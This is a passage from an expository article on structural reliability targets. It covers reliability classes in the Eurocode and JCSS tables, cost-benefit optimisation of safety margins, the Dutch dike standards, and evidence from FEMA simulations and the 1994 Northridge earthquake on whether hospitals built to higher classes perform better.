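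The Eurocode's reliability indices for its middle class, 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for 50 years, match those in a 1981 German study by König and Hosser. Vrouwenvelder separates the central value of a target from how targets differ between classes. He seems to connect the central value with calibration to previous codes. For the differences between classes, he lists economics, the number of people killed, the risk to each individual and the environment.

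The individual risk can't explain the steps on its own. Vrouwenvelder writes the criterion as

P(failure) × P(death | failure) < c × 10⁻⁵ per year,

where c depends on such things as the cost of safety measures and how voluntary the risk is. If c is 1 and a collapse would kill a given occupant one time in ten, the building may have a failure probability of up to 10⁻⁴ a year. The limit is the same for a cottage with one occupant and a tower with a thousand. To justify a stricter target for the tower, code writers have to give weight to the total number of deaths or to the economic damage, and the Nordic table's uniform factor of ten suggests that they did so by judgement.

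### How far national targets differed

Countries with similar buildings set different safety targets, which suggests that long experience had not pointed to one correct level. In Vrouwenvelder's list from around 1985, the German one-year reliability index is 4.7 and the Nordic one is 4.2, which allows a failure probability ten times higher. The list also has 3.3 for Belgium, 3.6 for the Netherlands and 3.0 for the United States, which appear to be 50-year values. The German 50-year equivalent is 3.8, so the American target allows a failure probability about nineteen times higher than the German one.

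An international survey in 2000 found that countries still disagreed about both the level of the targets and the steps between them. It plotted one-year targets from twelve countries on a scale from 3.1 to 5.0. Seven countries, including Canada, China and Sweden, had a range of targets for different kinds of structure, while the other five, including Germany, Britain and the United States, had a single value. Argentina's range was about twice as wide as Denmark's.

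These differences probably exaggerate how much the buildings themselves differ. Vrouwenvelder notes that some targets are averages and others are minimums. The index also depends on the assumed distributions. Switching Köhler's bar from a normal to a Gumbel load lowers its index from 3.8 to about 2.9, a bigger change than the gap between the German and American 50-year targets.

### Does calibration inherit experience or old guesses?

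The same bar shows why many engineers defend calibration. Suppose a country has used bars of this size for decades and is satisfied with the results. If its code writers switched from a normal to a Gumbel distribution but kept the target at 3.8, they would require much thicker bars, even though the loads and the steel had not changed. If they calibrated instead, they would lower the target to 2.9 and keep the bar the same size. An error in the model then largely cancels out, because it affects old and new designs alike.

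This is a good argument for the central values, at least for common loads. Floors carry furniture and people every day, so a widespread shortage of strength would soon become obvious. The argument is weaker for rare loads. Olive View complied with a code that had evolved over decades, but few modern hospitals had ever experienced such strong shaking. Their survival until 1971 was therefore little evidence of their strength, and calibrating to that code would have preserved its faults.

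The argument hardly applies to the steps between classes. In 1976, American engineers had no long record of specially strengthened hospitals to calibrate against, because until a few years earlier they had designed hospitals much like other buildings. Later experience can't easily show whether the steps are the right size either. Suppose a country observes 5,000 hospitals for 50 years. With a one-year index of 4.7, the expected number of failures is about 0.3, and with an index of 5.2 it is about 0.02. The most likely result in both cases is no failures, even though one target is thirteen times stricter. Any collapses would probably involve gross errors, which the indices leave out.

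The factor of 1.5 could be a good choice even though no calculation produced it. The Applied Technology Council was right that acceptable risk is partly a question of policy, and a committee that had just seen two hospitals fail had reasons to ask for more strength. But later users may mistake the choice for a finding. Under ASCE 7, an engineer can now justify an unusual hospital design by showing that its chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is no more than 2.5 per cent. That target largely restates the extra 50 per cent from 1976, although it looks like an independent measure of safety.

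## How much extra safety would cost-benefit reasoning ask for?

Code committees mostly chose the steps between classes by judgement, but designers can also calculate them. They add the cost of extra strength to the expected losses from failure, and choose the strength with the lowest total. In the simplest version, a building whose collapse would cost ten times as much should be one-tenth as likely to collapse. How much extra strength this takes depends on how quickly the chance of collapse falls as the building gets stronger.

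### Minimising the total cost

Vrouwenvelder writes the total cost of a structure as

C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_f·exp(−X/a).

Here X is the safety margin, C₁ is the price of one unit of it, and C₀ covers the costs that don't depend on X. The last term is the expected loss, which is the number of years n times the loss C_f if the structure fails times the yearly failure probability P = exp(−X/a). The constant a is the extra margin needed to divide P by e, about 2.7.

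More margin raises the second term and lowers the third. The total is lowest where one more unit of margin would cost exactly as much as it saves, so that C₁ = (nC_f/a)·exp(−X/a). This gives

P = aC₁/(nC_f) and X = a·ln(nC_f/(aC₁)).

Suppose dividing the failure probability by e costs €10,000, a failure would cost €20 million, and the building will stand for 50 years. The best failure probability is then 1 in 100,000 a year. If a failure would cost €200 million instead, the best probability is 1 in a million a year. The extra margin is a·ln 10, or 2.3a, which costs €23,000. The expected loss over the 50 years is €10,000 in both cases, because at the optimum it always equals aC₁.

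For Köhler's bar with a normally distributed load, a is about 0.14 square millimetres near the usual target, so a tenfold reduction in failure probability requires 12 per cent more steel. The Eurocode multiplier of 1.1 makes failure of the bar nearly seven times less likely. By cost-benefit reasoning, it would suit a concert hall whose collapse would cost about seven times as much as an office's.

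The formula counts a loss in 50 years the same as a loss today. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, includes an interest rate and a yearly rate at which structures become obsolete. For small failure probabilities, this mainly replaces n with 1 divided by the sum of the two rates. If both rates are 2 per cent, n falls from 50 to 25 and the best failure probability for the €20 million building doubles to 1 in 50,000. Raising the interest rate to 5 per cent increases that probability to about 1 in 29,000. These changes are small compared with the effect of a tenfold larger loss. Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, likewise found that the optimum depends mainly on the costs of construction, failure and extra safety, and less on the discount rate.

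### Heavier tails

The modest price of extra safety in this example comes from the exponential, under which each additional unit of margin removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. Other hazards are less forgiving. If the failure probability follows a power law, P = X⁻ᵏ, the total cost is lowest at

X = (knC_f/C₁)^(1/(k+1)),

so the best margin grows as the loss to the power 1/(k+1). The table shows what happens when the loss is ten times larger.

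| Failure probability | Change in the best margin | Change in the best failure probability | Change in the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−X/a) | Add 2.3a | Divide by 10 | None |
| X⁻¹⁰ | Multiply by 1.23 | Divide by 8.1 | Multiply by 1.23 |
| X⁻³ | Multiply by 1.78 | Divide by 5.6 | Multiply by 1.78 |
| X⁻¹·⁵ | Multiply by 2.51 | Divide by 4.0 | Multiply by 2.51 |

With a heavy tail, the designer should add much more margin and still accept a higher expected loss, because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last.

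Earthquakes are the obvious application, since the European seismic standard assumes a power law with k around 3. If failure probability falls with strength in the same way, and the cost of strength is proportional to the design force, then an importance factor of 1.5 is right for a building whose failure would cost about five times (1.5⁴) as much as an ordinary building's. The older European factor of 1.4 corresponds to a loss nearly four times that of an ordinary building. Those ratios are plausible for a hospital, though nobody seems to have used them to choose the factors.

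Records often can't show which kind of tail a hazard has. A power law with k = 3 and a suitable exponential curve can agree exactly at probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, where there may be some data. Both require a margin of 10 units at 1 in 1,000, but at 1 in a million the exponential requires 26 units and the power law requires 100.

### The Dutch dikes

The best-known use of this reasoning followed the North Sea flood of 1 February 1953, which killed over 1,800 people in the Netherlands and broke the dikes in 67 places. The government appointed the Delta Commission, which asked mathematicians in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be. Van Dantzig (1956) published their method in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

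Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record at each place. In 1939 the engineer Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that their frequency fell exponentially with height. Later analysis of the most dangerous type of storm suggested that the yearly chance of the sea rising above a given level halves with every 25 centimetres added to that level. The records showed no sign of an upper limit.

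Van Dantzig assumed that the sea would destroy everything in a polder (an area of low-lying land enclosed by dikes) if it rose above the dike's critical level, and would do no damage otherwise. If heightening the dike costs k per metre, the polder's contents are worth V, the sea now exceeds the critical level with a yearly probability of p₀, and the interest rate is r, the best amount to add is

X = (1/α)·ln(αp₀V/(rk)),

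where α is the rate at which the probability falls per metre. This is the same optimum as before, with 1/α in place of a. If 25 centimetres halves the probability, each doubling of the value behind the dike justifies another 25 centimetres, and a tenfold increase justifies 83.

He then allowed for the growth of wealth, which partly cancels the interest rate, and for the sinking of the dikes relative to the sea, which he estimated at about 70 centimetres a century. Several of the constants were little better than guesses, so he looked for a height that would be sufficient under the worst realistic assumptions. Using the most pessimistic value for every constant at once, he got a critical level of 6.73 metres, compared with 4.25 metres at the time. He thought that combination too pessimistic and settled on about 6 metres.

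Van Dantzig could not find a satisfactory way to include deaths. Any sum per life that people would accept as a general norm raised the dikes by a barely perceptible amount, which he thought technically impossible to build and emotionally unacceptable. By his figures, doubling the material loss would have valued each of the 1953 deaths at about a million guilders (he writes 100,000, apparently a slip). He recommended multiplying the material loss by a more or less arbitrary factor to cover deaths, disorder and shock, and letting the authorities choose that factor. The calculation behind the 6.73 metres uses a factor of 2, which adds only about a quarter of a metre.

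According to ENW, a Dutch expert network on flood protection, the Delta Commission calculated an appropriate flood probability of 1 in 125,000 a year for the province of South Holland. The resulting legal standard required dikes there to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year. Dikes, like buildings, can usually survive more than their design load, so ENW thinks the actual flood probability may have been around 1 in 100,000 a year.

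Van Dantzig's solution returns the flood probability to the same value each time the dikes are raised. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, points out that this is wrong in a growing economy. The expected yearly loss should stay within a constant range, so the flood probability has to fall as the land behind the dike becomes more valuable. At the 1.9 per cent yearly growth that Dutch planners later assumed, the value doubles in about 37 years, and the dikes then need another 25 centimetres to hold the expected loss steady, on top of what sinking requires. Eijgenraam and Morks (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, had already criticised the legal standards because they rested on an incomplete and incorrect comparison of costs and damage.

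### The standards since 2017

New Dutch flood standards took effect with an amended Water Act on 1 January 2017. They apply to 234 stretches of dike, averaging 15 kilometres, and limit the probability of flooding rather than specifying a water level. On ENW's map, the maximum yearly probability ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, mostly in steps of a factor of about three.

Each standard starts from two calculations. The first gives everyone the same minimum protection, a yearly chance of dying in a flood of no more than 1 in 100,000. This individual risk is

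flood probability × chance of dying in the flood × (1 − fraction of people evacuated).

In a large, deep polder, a flood kills about 1 per cent of those present, so without evacuation the highest allowed flood probability is 1 in 1,000 a year. A small, deep polder can fill so quickly that a flood kills 10 per cent, which lowers the limit to 1 in 10,000. This condition determines the standard for about a third of the stretches.

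The second calculation is a cost-benefit analysis in van Dantzig's tradition. It values each death at €6.7 million, adds €12,500 for each person the flood affects, and uses a discount rate of 5.5 per cent and the conditions expected in 2050. The standard is based on this analysis wherever it gives a lower flood probability than the minimum protection does. ENW says the standards give an almost equal risk across the flood-prone area. The simple formula gives much the same result, because the expected loss at the optimal level of protection doesn't depend on how much there is to lose.

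Officials and politicians adopted many of the results as calculated and adjusted others. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* says that choosing a standard is ultimately a political decision, because it involves more than material costs and benefits.

### The JCSS table

Few structural engineers do a calculation like this for each project. JCSS offers a table of one-year reliability indices, which it derived from cost-benefit analyses of simple example structures. The columns depend on a loss ratio ρ, which is the sum of the construction cost and the direct costs of failure, divided by the construction cost. The rows depend on how expensive extra safety is.

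| Relative cost of extra safety | Minor consequences, ρ below 2 | Moderate consequences, ρ from 2 to 5 | Large consequences, ρ from 5 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1; 10⁻³ | 3.3; 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7; 10⁻⁴ |
| Normal | 3.7; 10⁻⁴ | 4.2; 10⁻⁵ | 4.4; 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small | 4.2; 10⁻⁵ | 4.4; 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7; 10⁻⁶ |

(The second figure in each cell is the approximate yearly failure probability. Farm buildings have minor consequences, offices and flats moderate ones, and hospitals, theatres and major bridges large ones.)

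The step from an office to a hospital fits the theory well, because the middle of the range for ρ roughly doubles, from 3.5 to 7.5, and with normal safety costs the tolerated probability halves. The step from a barn to an office is harder to justify on money alone, because the probability falls tenfold while ρ again only about doubles. From one side of the table to the other, ρ rises by a factor of ten at most, while the probability falls by a factor of ten to twenty. JCSS says the values are compatible with both calibration studies and cost-benefit analysis, which may explain some of the mismatch.

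The cost of extra safety makes a much larger difference. Moving from the top row to the bottom lowers the tolerated probability about a hundredfold in every column. Yet Vrouwenvelder, in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice*, notes that most national codes don't explicitly take this cost into account. They reflect it only indirectly, for example through looser targets for existing buildings. One reason may be that the rows are hard to use. Köhler complains that the tables don't clearly define the cost classes, which leaves the choice of a target ambiguous.

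JCSS advises designers to choose a lower reliability class where loads or strengths are very uncertain, with a standard deviation above 40 per cent of the mean, as in many earthquake problems. The formula for the optimum also gives a higher failure probability when uncertainty is greater. Suppose the parameter a doubles for the building with the €20 million loss, so that the same reduction in risk takes twice as much margin. The owner should then buy 88 per cent more margin but still accept a failure probability of 1 in 50,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. JCSS recommends a higher class if every standard deviation is below 10 per cent, because the extra safety then costs very little.

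### Gross errors, and structures not worth building

The JCSS values leave out gross errors, but as Köhler explains, this need not change the best margin. That margin depends on how quickly the failure probability falls as the margin grows, so adding a constant to the probability makes no difference. If design mistakes cause failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year however strong the building is, the best design for the €20 million building still has a calculated failure probability of 1 in 100,000.

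That argument assumes that extra strength does little to help a building survive a mistake. Where it does help, the best margin is larger than the formula gives. Otherwise, better checking could reduce the total probability of failure far more than a stricter class would. Reducing the calculated probability tenfold, to 1 in a million, would lower the total by only 8 per cent, from 1.1 to 1.01 in 10,000.

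Gross errors also matter for the decision to build at all. JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis where ρ is above 10 and the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, and adds that the conclusion might be not to build the structure. The formula for the best margin cannot lead to that conclusion because it assumes the structure will be built, so the owner must also compare the lowest total cost with the benefit of having the structure.

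If the tail is exponential and margin reduces the risk from every cause of failure, a larger loss rarely changes whether a structure is worth building. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds only €23,000 to the lowest total cost in the example. With a power law and k = 3, the combined cost of safety and expected failure rises by 78 per cent each time, so it eventually exceeds any fixed benefit. If margin cannot reduce part of the risk, the expected cost of that part grows in proportion to the loss. For example, errors that cause failure at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year have an expected cost of 0.5 per cent of the loss over 50 years. A structure worth €10 million more than it cost would therefore not be worth building if its failure could cost over €2 billion, unless the owner could make errors rarer or their consequences smaller.

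### How the steps in the standards compare

*Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2014) compares the main international targets. The comparison below uses a 50-year period for EN 1990 and JCSS, and the structure's working life for the 1998 edition of ISO 2394, an international standard on structural reliability.

| Standard | Reliability indices, lowest to highest class | Reduction in failure probability from class to class |
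|---|---|---|
| EN 1990 | 3.3, 3.8, 4.3 | 7 and 8 times |
| JCSS, normal cost of safety | 2.6, 3.2, 3.5 | 8 and 2.5 times |
| ISO 2394 (1998), moderate cost of safety | 1.3, 2.3, 3.1, 3.8 | 9, 11 and 13 times |

(The JCSS figures assume that failures in different years are independent. Their steps come from the indices rather than from JCSS's rounded probabilities.)

EN 1990 and JCSS differ most in the step between their two highest classes. If the best failure probability is inversely proportional to the loss, the Eurocode step implies that a concert hall's collapse costs about eight times as much as an office's, while the JCSS step implies about two and a half times. ISO's steps are the largest, but they are a poor guide to how much safer a hospital should be than an office, because the 1998 edition recommends only the values for great consequences when the failure is a collapse. Those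 values are 3.1, 3.8 or 4.3, depending on the cost of safety. The edition's successor adopted the JCSS table.

EN 1990 is also stricter overall. Its one-year index for offices is 4.7, compared with 4.2 in the JCSS table for normal safety costs and 4.4 for low ones, so it allows about a tenth of the failure probability that JCSS allows at normal costs. Köhler found no documentation of how the drafters derived 4.7, and regards it as inconsistent with attempts to calculate a target from costs or from the value of saving lives. In his model, designs with the ordinary Eurocode factors fall short of 4.7.

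### Larger factors for wind and snow

While preparing the second generation of Eurocodes, European researchers calculated which load factors would come closest to the existing target. The JRC reports a set with 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for loads from people and furniture, compared with 1.5 for all three in the code. The factor for permanent loads would fall from 1.35 to 1.20. The increases for wind and snow are several times the 10 per cent step between consequence classes.

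JRC urged caution about such a jump, and the standard kept its existing factors. JRC argued that the theory was open to question, that the existing factors had no record of poor performance that called for urgent change, and that the economic consequences could be far-reaching.

Later work supports the doubts about the theory. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2023), in *Calibration of partial factors for actions in the Eurocodes*, repeated the exercise for steel, concrete, timber and masonry members. Without further corrections, the factors that brought the reliability index closest to 3.8 were 2.52 for snow and 2.14 for wind. But national load maps tend to overstate loads. In Germany, snow loads based on weather records average only 71 per cent of the official values, and wind pressures average 83 per cent.

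Once the calculation includes this hidden margin, the best factor falls to between 1.80 and 1.96 for snow and between 1.76 and 2.00 for wind, depending on how the exaggeration varies from place to place. If the code keeps 1.35 for permanent loads and uses a single factor for all the others, the best value for that factor is between 1.47 and 1.57, almost the same as now. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) concludes that ignoring the exaggeration would raise the factors without justification and waste material. However, *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends slightly larger factors for wind and snow.

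Such optimisation can show whether factors match a target, but not whether the target is worth its cost. Köhler proposes choosing the factors that directly minimise the expected total cost of all the structures a code covers, without first setting a target. In the German figures, where the official snow load is 40 per cent above the measured one, an ordinary warehouse gets four times as much extra margin on snow as the top consequence class would add.

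### What a society can pay to save a life

All of these calculations need a figure for deaths. Van Dantzig looked at what the Dutch state spent on preventing other accidents and found no consistent practice. The life quality index, which engineers developed in the 1990s, starts from income and life expectancy instead. In its usual form it is

L = g^q·ℓ,

where g is yearly income per head, ℓ is life expectancy, and q reflects how people divide their time between work and leisure. A safety measure is worthwhile if the longer lives it brings raise L by at least as much as its cost lowers it. If q is 0.2, for example, a society should be willing to give up 5 per cent of its income for a 1 per cent increase in life expectancy.

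Economists and engineers use the index to calculate how much a society can afford to spend to prevent one death. At an interest rate of 2 per cent, Köhler's table gives $4.8 million for Australia, $3.2 million for the United States, $0.8 million for Brazil and $54,000 for Mali, in 2008 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. He stresses that these amounts describe what a country can pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone's life is worth. Even so, if extra strength cost the same in Mali as in the United States, the rule would allow a failure probability about sixty times higher in Mali.

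The 2015 edition of ISO 2394 uses this amount to set a minimum level of safety. For an exponential tail, the limit is

P ≤ aC₁(γ + ω)/(W·N),

where γ is the interest rate, ω the obsolescence rate, W the amount a society can pay to prevent a death, and N the expected number of deaths if the structure fails. For the €20 million building, with 2 per cent for each rate, ten expected deaths and a W of €3 million, the limit is about 1 in 75,000 a year. The owner's own optimum was 1 in 50,000, which isn't safe enough. The €20 million evidently left out most of the value of the ten lives. If the owner adds €30 million for them, the best probability falls to 1 in 125,000, well within the limit. The minimum therefore constrains mainly owners who ignore deaths, or who discount the future more steeply than society does.

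If the number of deaths, N, rises from ten to a hundred, the permitted probability of failure falls tenfold, so a death in a disaster counts the same as a death in a small accident.

### Aversion to many deaths at once

Some regulators want the limit on a failure's probability to fall faster than the number of deaths rises. A risk-averse rule might be P < c/N², under which a failure that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. In the cost-benefit formula, this is equivalent to making the loss proportional to the square of the death toll, so each death in a disaster that kills 1,000 counts as much as ten deaths in one that kills 100.

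The extra margin such a rule requires again depends on the tail. With an exponential tail, each tenfold rise in deaths adds 4.6a to the margin instead of 2.3a. With a power-law tail and k = 3, cutting the probability a hundredfold instead of tenfold multiplies the margin by 4.6 instead of 2.2.

The best case for aversion is that the harm from a disaster can grow faster than the death toll. Van Dantzig pointed out that the more land a flood covers, the fewer resources remain to house people, find them work and reclaim the land. He expected the loss to rise sharply at some unknown point where those resources run out, and to level off only where "the whole national existence becomes impossible". He also questioned whether an average is the right guide when a society faces few risks of comparable size. An insurer with thousands of policies can rely on good years to pay for bad ones, but a country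 that loses its most productive province may never have enough good years to make up for it.

However, a strict limit on large disasters can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose one programme would remove a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another, for the same money, would prevent two deaths every year in separate accidents. The first saves one life a year on average and the second saves two, but the squared rule still favours the first, by a score of 1,000 to 2. Van Dantzig noticed that governments similarly paid very large sums per life in a few cases that attracted public attention, but refused small sums that would have saved many more people.

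An extra penalty for large losses can also count the same harm twice. Köhler's loss term already includes every consequence beyond rebuilding, and he shows that only its average affects the optimum. If the analyst has included the cost of a collapsed regional economy, a further penalty for size needs a separate justification. It seems better to estimate such knock-on losses directly where possible, since there is no more reason to use an exponent of 2 for a national catastrophe than 1.5 or 3. Where nobody can estimate them, as van Dantzig thought was true of the largest floods, the exponent is a policy choice, and the calculation can only show what that choice costs.

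TU Delft's *Safety Standards* argues more broadly that economic optimisation is often not enough where lives are at risk, and that regulators should look at both the total harm and its distribution. The Dutch dike standards do both, by capping each person's risk and separately checking the risk of large disasters. If all the dikes meet the standards, the yearly chance of a flood that kills 10,000 people or more is about 1 in 100,000 for the whole country. The neutral limit for a single Canadian dam would be 1 in 10 million for the same death toll. ENW considers the Dutch figure low enough compared with other risks and the benefits they bring. The potential for many deaths at once affected the standards for only six of the 234 dike stretches, all in the south-west, between the major rivers and the sea.

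## Do buildings in the higher classes perform better?

Buildings in the higher classes are stronger, and simulations and real earthquakes suggest that they are less likely to collapse. In simulations, an importance factor of 1.5 typically cuts the chance of collapse by about half, while ASCE 7's targets require a fourfold reduction. The factor is less effective at keeping a hospital open, because pipes, power supplies and equipment often fail even when the building's frame is sound.

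Modern buildings collapse too rarely for anyone to compare the classes by counting failures. Simulations can subject one design to any number of earthquakes, but their results depend on how accurate the model is. Evidence from real disasters doesn't depend on a model, but there are few such disasters, and the buildings they hit differ in many ways besides their design loads.

### Simulated collapses

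The most direct test is in FEMA's *Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024). Engineers modelled 31 types of building, from one-storey wooden houses and shops to 18-storey towers with concrete walls. They gave each type an importance factor of 1.0 and then 1.5. They used the standard FEMA P-695 procedure, which applies 22 pairs of recorded ground motions to a computer model and scales up each record until the building collapses.

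The result is a collapse margin, M. It is the shaking at which half the records bring the building down, divided by the shaking in the maximum considered earthquake, with a correction for the unusual character of very rare shaking. The chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is then

P = Φ(−ln M / σ),

where σ measures the variation between earthquakes and the uncertainty in the model, and is typically about 0.6. With that value, ASCE 7's targets of 10 per cent for ordinary buildings and 2.5 per cent for category IV require margins of 2.16 and 3.25. An importance factor of 1.5 makes up the difference only if resistance to collapse grows in proportion to strength.

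FEMA tested the buildings at the lower boundary of what it calls very high shaking, and at 1.5 and 2 times that level. For each test, the engineers designed the building for that level of shaking.

| Shaking relative to the boundary | Ordinary designs that met the 10% target | Category IV designs that met the 2.5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| 1.5 | 11 of 31 | 4 of 31 |
| 2 | 6 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

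About 43 million people live or work in the American regions where the level of shaking is above the boundary. The level is close to the boundary in Charleston, South Carolina, and two to three times the boundary in San Bernardino, California, depending on the type of building.

The importance factor did reduce the chance of collapse in every type of building. The table gives four examples at the boundary.

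| Building | Chance of collapse, factor 1.0 | Chance of collapse, factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-storey commercial building, wooden walls | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Four-storey building, steel braces | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Eight-storey building, concrete walls | 12.2% | 7.3% |
| Nine-storey building, steel frame without braces | 12.8% | 8.3% |

The factor divided the chance of collapse by 1.5 to 3.5 across the 31 types, with a median of 2.2. No type achieved the fourfold reduction from 10 to 2.5 per cent.

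Some of this reduction comes from an assumption, because FEMA made σ depend partly on the risk category. For the four-storey wooden building, the extra strength raised the margin from 2.50 to 2.99, while the σ implied by the results fell from about 0.59 to 0.52. If σ had stayed at 0.59, the chance of collapse would have been about 3.1 per cent instead of 1.8, and the category IV version would have missed its target.

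### Why extra strength helps less than expected

Designing the buildings for 50 per cent more force enabled them to withstand only 3 to 30 per cent more shaking. In some of them, much of the strength comes from parts that designers don't count. In a wooden apartment building, for example, the plasterboard inside and the stucco outside also resist earthquakes. A designer who applies the importance factor strengthens the structural walls but not the plasterboard, so the building's total strength rises by less than 50 per cent.

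The more general problem is that extra strength does little to increase how far a storey can lean before the building collapses. The steel-braced buildings in the study collapsed when a storey leaned by about 10 per cent of its height, however strong the building was. Stronger shaking makes a building lean further, so doubling both the shaking and the design strength still brings the building closer to its limit. This is why fewer designs met their targets at the higher levels of shaking.

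FEMA estimates that category IV would need an importance factor of about 1.8 to 2.1 to reach its target, assuming the ordinary version of the building just meets its own target. This estimate fits the study's other results for wooden buildings of three to five storeys reasonably well. For each building, the study lists the values of R/I (the number by which designers divide the earthquake force) that would give exactly a 10 per cent or a 2.5 per cent chance of collapse at the boundary. Reducing the chance from 10 to 2.5 per cent takes 1.6 to 2.4 times the design strength in these wooden buildings.

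For steel and concrete, the estimate looks too low. A 12-storey building with concrete walls has a 10 per cent chance of collapse at an R/I of 15 and a 2.5 per cent chance at 3.9, so meeting the stricter target takes nearly four times the design strength. One three-storey steel frame reached 2.5 per cent only at an R/I of 1, meaning it was designed for the full force of the shaking with no allowance for yielding. That is over five times the strength ASCE 7 requires of such a frame in category IV. Five other steel and concrete designs didn't reach the target at any strength the engineers modelled. For buildings like these, it may make more sense to reduce the movement, and FEMA recommends research on dampers and on isolation systems, which partly separate a building from the moving ground.

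Most of these results come from simplified models. As a check, the engineers designed a nine-storey steel frame in detail and found a 5.6 per cent chance of collapse at the boundary, about half the figure from the simplified version. At twice the boundary, the ordinary frame had an 8.1 per cent chance of collapse and the category IV frame 8.0 per cent. The importance factor made almost no difference, possibly because the ordinary frame could already resist 3.8 times its design force. This comparison covers only one pair of designs, but it is the most detailed in the study.

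The results also depend on the choice of earthquake records. With the standard records, the category IV versions of all five wooden apartment buildings met the 2.5 per cent target at the boundary. Only the one-storey and two-storey buildings met it with records from close to a fault, where the ground can move in large sudden pulses.

FEMA is more confident in how the chance of collapse changes from case to case than in the individual percentages. It finds that the results for wooden apartment buildings are consistent with damage in the 1994 Northridge and 1995 Kobe earthquakes, but the steel and concrete systems have rarely experienced shaking above the boundary in the United States. The Applied Technology Council's *Q & A for Improving Performance of Buildings in Very High-Seismic Regions* (2024) reports that the project's engineers, based on experience, expect most ordinary buildings to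 have much less than a 10 per cent chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake. If they are right, many hospitals may meet the 2.5 per cent target even though the importance factor contributes less than its designers intended.

### California hospitals in 1994

When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, many hospitals had both old buildings and buildings that complied with the law California passed after the 1971 earthquake. Tokas's *Seismic Safety in California Hospitals* compares the two groups at 23 hospital sites. Inspectors tagged buildings red if people had to evacuate them, yellow if their use was restricted and green if they were safe.

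| Result | Older buildings (51) | Buildings under the hospital law (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Red tag | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Yellow tag | 17 (33%) | 1 (3%) |
| Green tag | 22 (43%) | 30 (97%) |
| Major damage to non-structural parts | 31 (61%) | 7 (23%) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the 12 red tags had been distributed at random among the 82 buildings, all of them would have landed on older buildings about 1 time in 500. The real odds are less certain, because buildings on the same site undergo similar shaking. The comparison includes only sites with at least one red or yellow tag, so it overstates how often California's hospital buildings in general were damaged.

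It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from the importance factor. The hospital law also required special structural detailing, thorough state review of the plans, continuous inspection during construction and testing of materials. Codes for ordinary buildings had also improved since the older hospitals were built. To isolate the effect of the hospital rules, one would need to compare the newer hospitals with nearby ordinary buildings of the same age. For the comparison to isolate the importance factor, those buildings would also need to have had the same checking and inspection.

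Thirty-one buildings are also too few to show whether hospitals meet the 2.5 per cent target. Even if all of them had experienced their maximum considered earthquake, and each had collapsed or survived independently, a 2.5 per cent chance of collapse per building would produce no collapses 46 per cent of the time. A 5 per cent chance would still produce none 20 per cent of the time. An earthquake without a collapse is therefore weak evidence for either figure.

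The newer hospitals' advantage over the older ones was much larger for structural damage than for non-structural damage. The share of buildings with a red or yellow tag was about one-eighteenth of the share among the older hospitals, but the share with major non-structural damage was more than a third of the older hospitals' share. In the California Health and Safety Code's *New State Responsibilities For Seismic Safety In Hospitals* (2007), the state legislature found that hospitals built under the law had very little structural damage, but that both old and new hospitals suffered damage to their architecture and to their power and water systems. This damage put some hospitals out of operation, led to evacuations and caused one death. In all, 23 hospitals suspended some or all of their operations.

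One of the hospitals that had to evacuate was the new Olive View, even though its designer had planned for stronger shaking than the code required. The water distribution system failed, and a hospital without water can't treat many patients. (The Health and Safety Code doesn't name Olive View, but it describes a hospital rebuilt under the law after a partial collapse in 1971.)

A 1989 survey of 490 Californian hospitals had already found such problems. In that survey, 419 hospitals had inadequate or only partially adequate anchorage for their equipment, and 205 had no emergency fuel for their main boilers. Most of the state's hospital beds were still in buildings that predated the law. After Northridge, California required that by 2030 every acute-care hospital building be able to provide services after a major earthquake. Tokas reports that the legislature kept this deadline while repeatedly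 postponing an earlier one for the most dangerous buildings.

### Staying open after an earthquake

Simulations of repair times point to the same weakness. *Resilient Seismic Design for Functional Recovery Using Prescriptive and Non-Prescriptive Design Methods* (Haselton, Cook and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of a fictitious 40-storey steel office tower in San Francisco, a 1975 version and one that meets the current code. A quick screening method put the chance of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake at 2 per cent for the 1975 tower and 0.2 per cent for the newer one. But after the weaker 475-year earthquake, the 1975 tower would be out of use for slightly over a year and the newer one for slightly under a year.

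The researchers then upgraded the new tower in four steps. They made the frame 50 per cent stronger, strengthened the equipment and its anchorage by the same amount, halved the permitted movement between floors, and added the bracing that category IV requires. Even with all four changes, they expected the tower to close after the 475-year earthquake and to take almost as long to reopen. The table gives their rough estimates of how often each kind of damage would help to keep the building closed. The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because several kinds can occur at once.

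| Damage | Ordinary design | Category IV design |
|---|---|---|
| Main structural frame | 50–75% | 40–50% |
| Cooling towers and air handling | 80–100% | 70–90% |
| Electrical controls and distribution | 80–100% | 60–90% |
| Chillers | 40–50% | 30–40% |
| Lifts | 40–50% | Under 10% |
| Partitions | 30–40% | 10–20% |

The category IV rules largely solved the problems with lifts and partitions, but the tower still couldn't reopen without cooling and electricity. The stronger frame also yields in the 475-year earthquake and needs repairs, just as the minimum-strength frame does. The code first divides the earthquake force by roughly 6 to 8, so a frame 50 per cent stronger than the minimum still has only about a fifth to a quarter of the strength it would need to avoid yielding.

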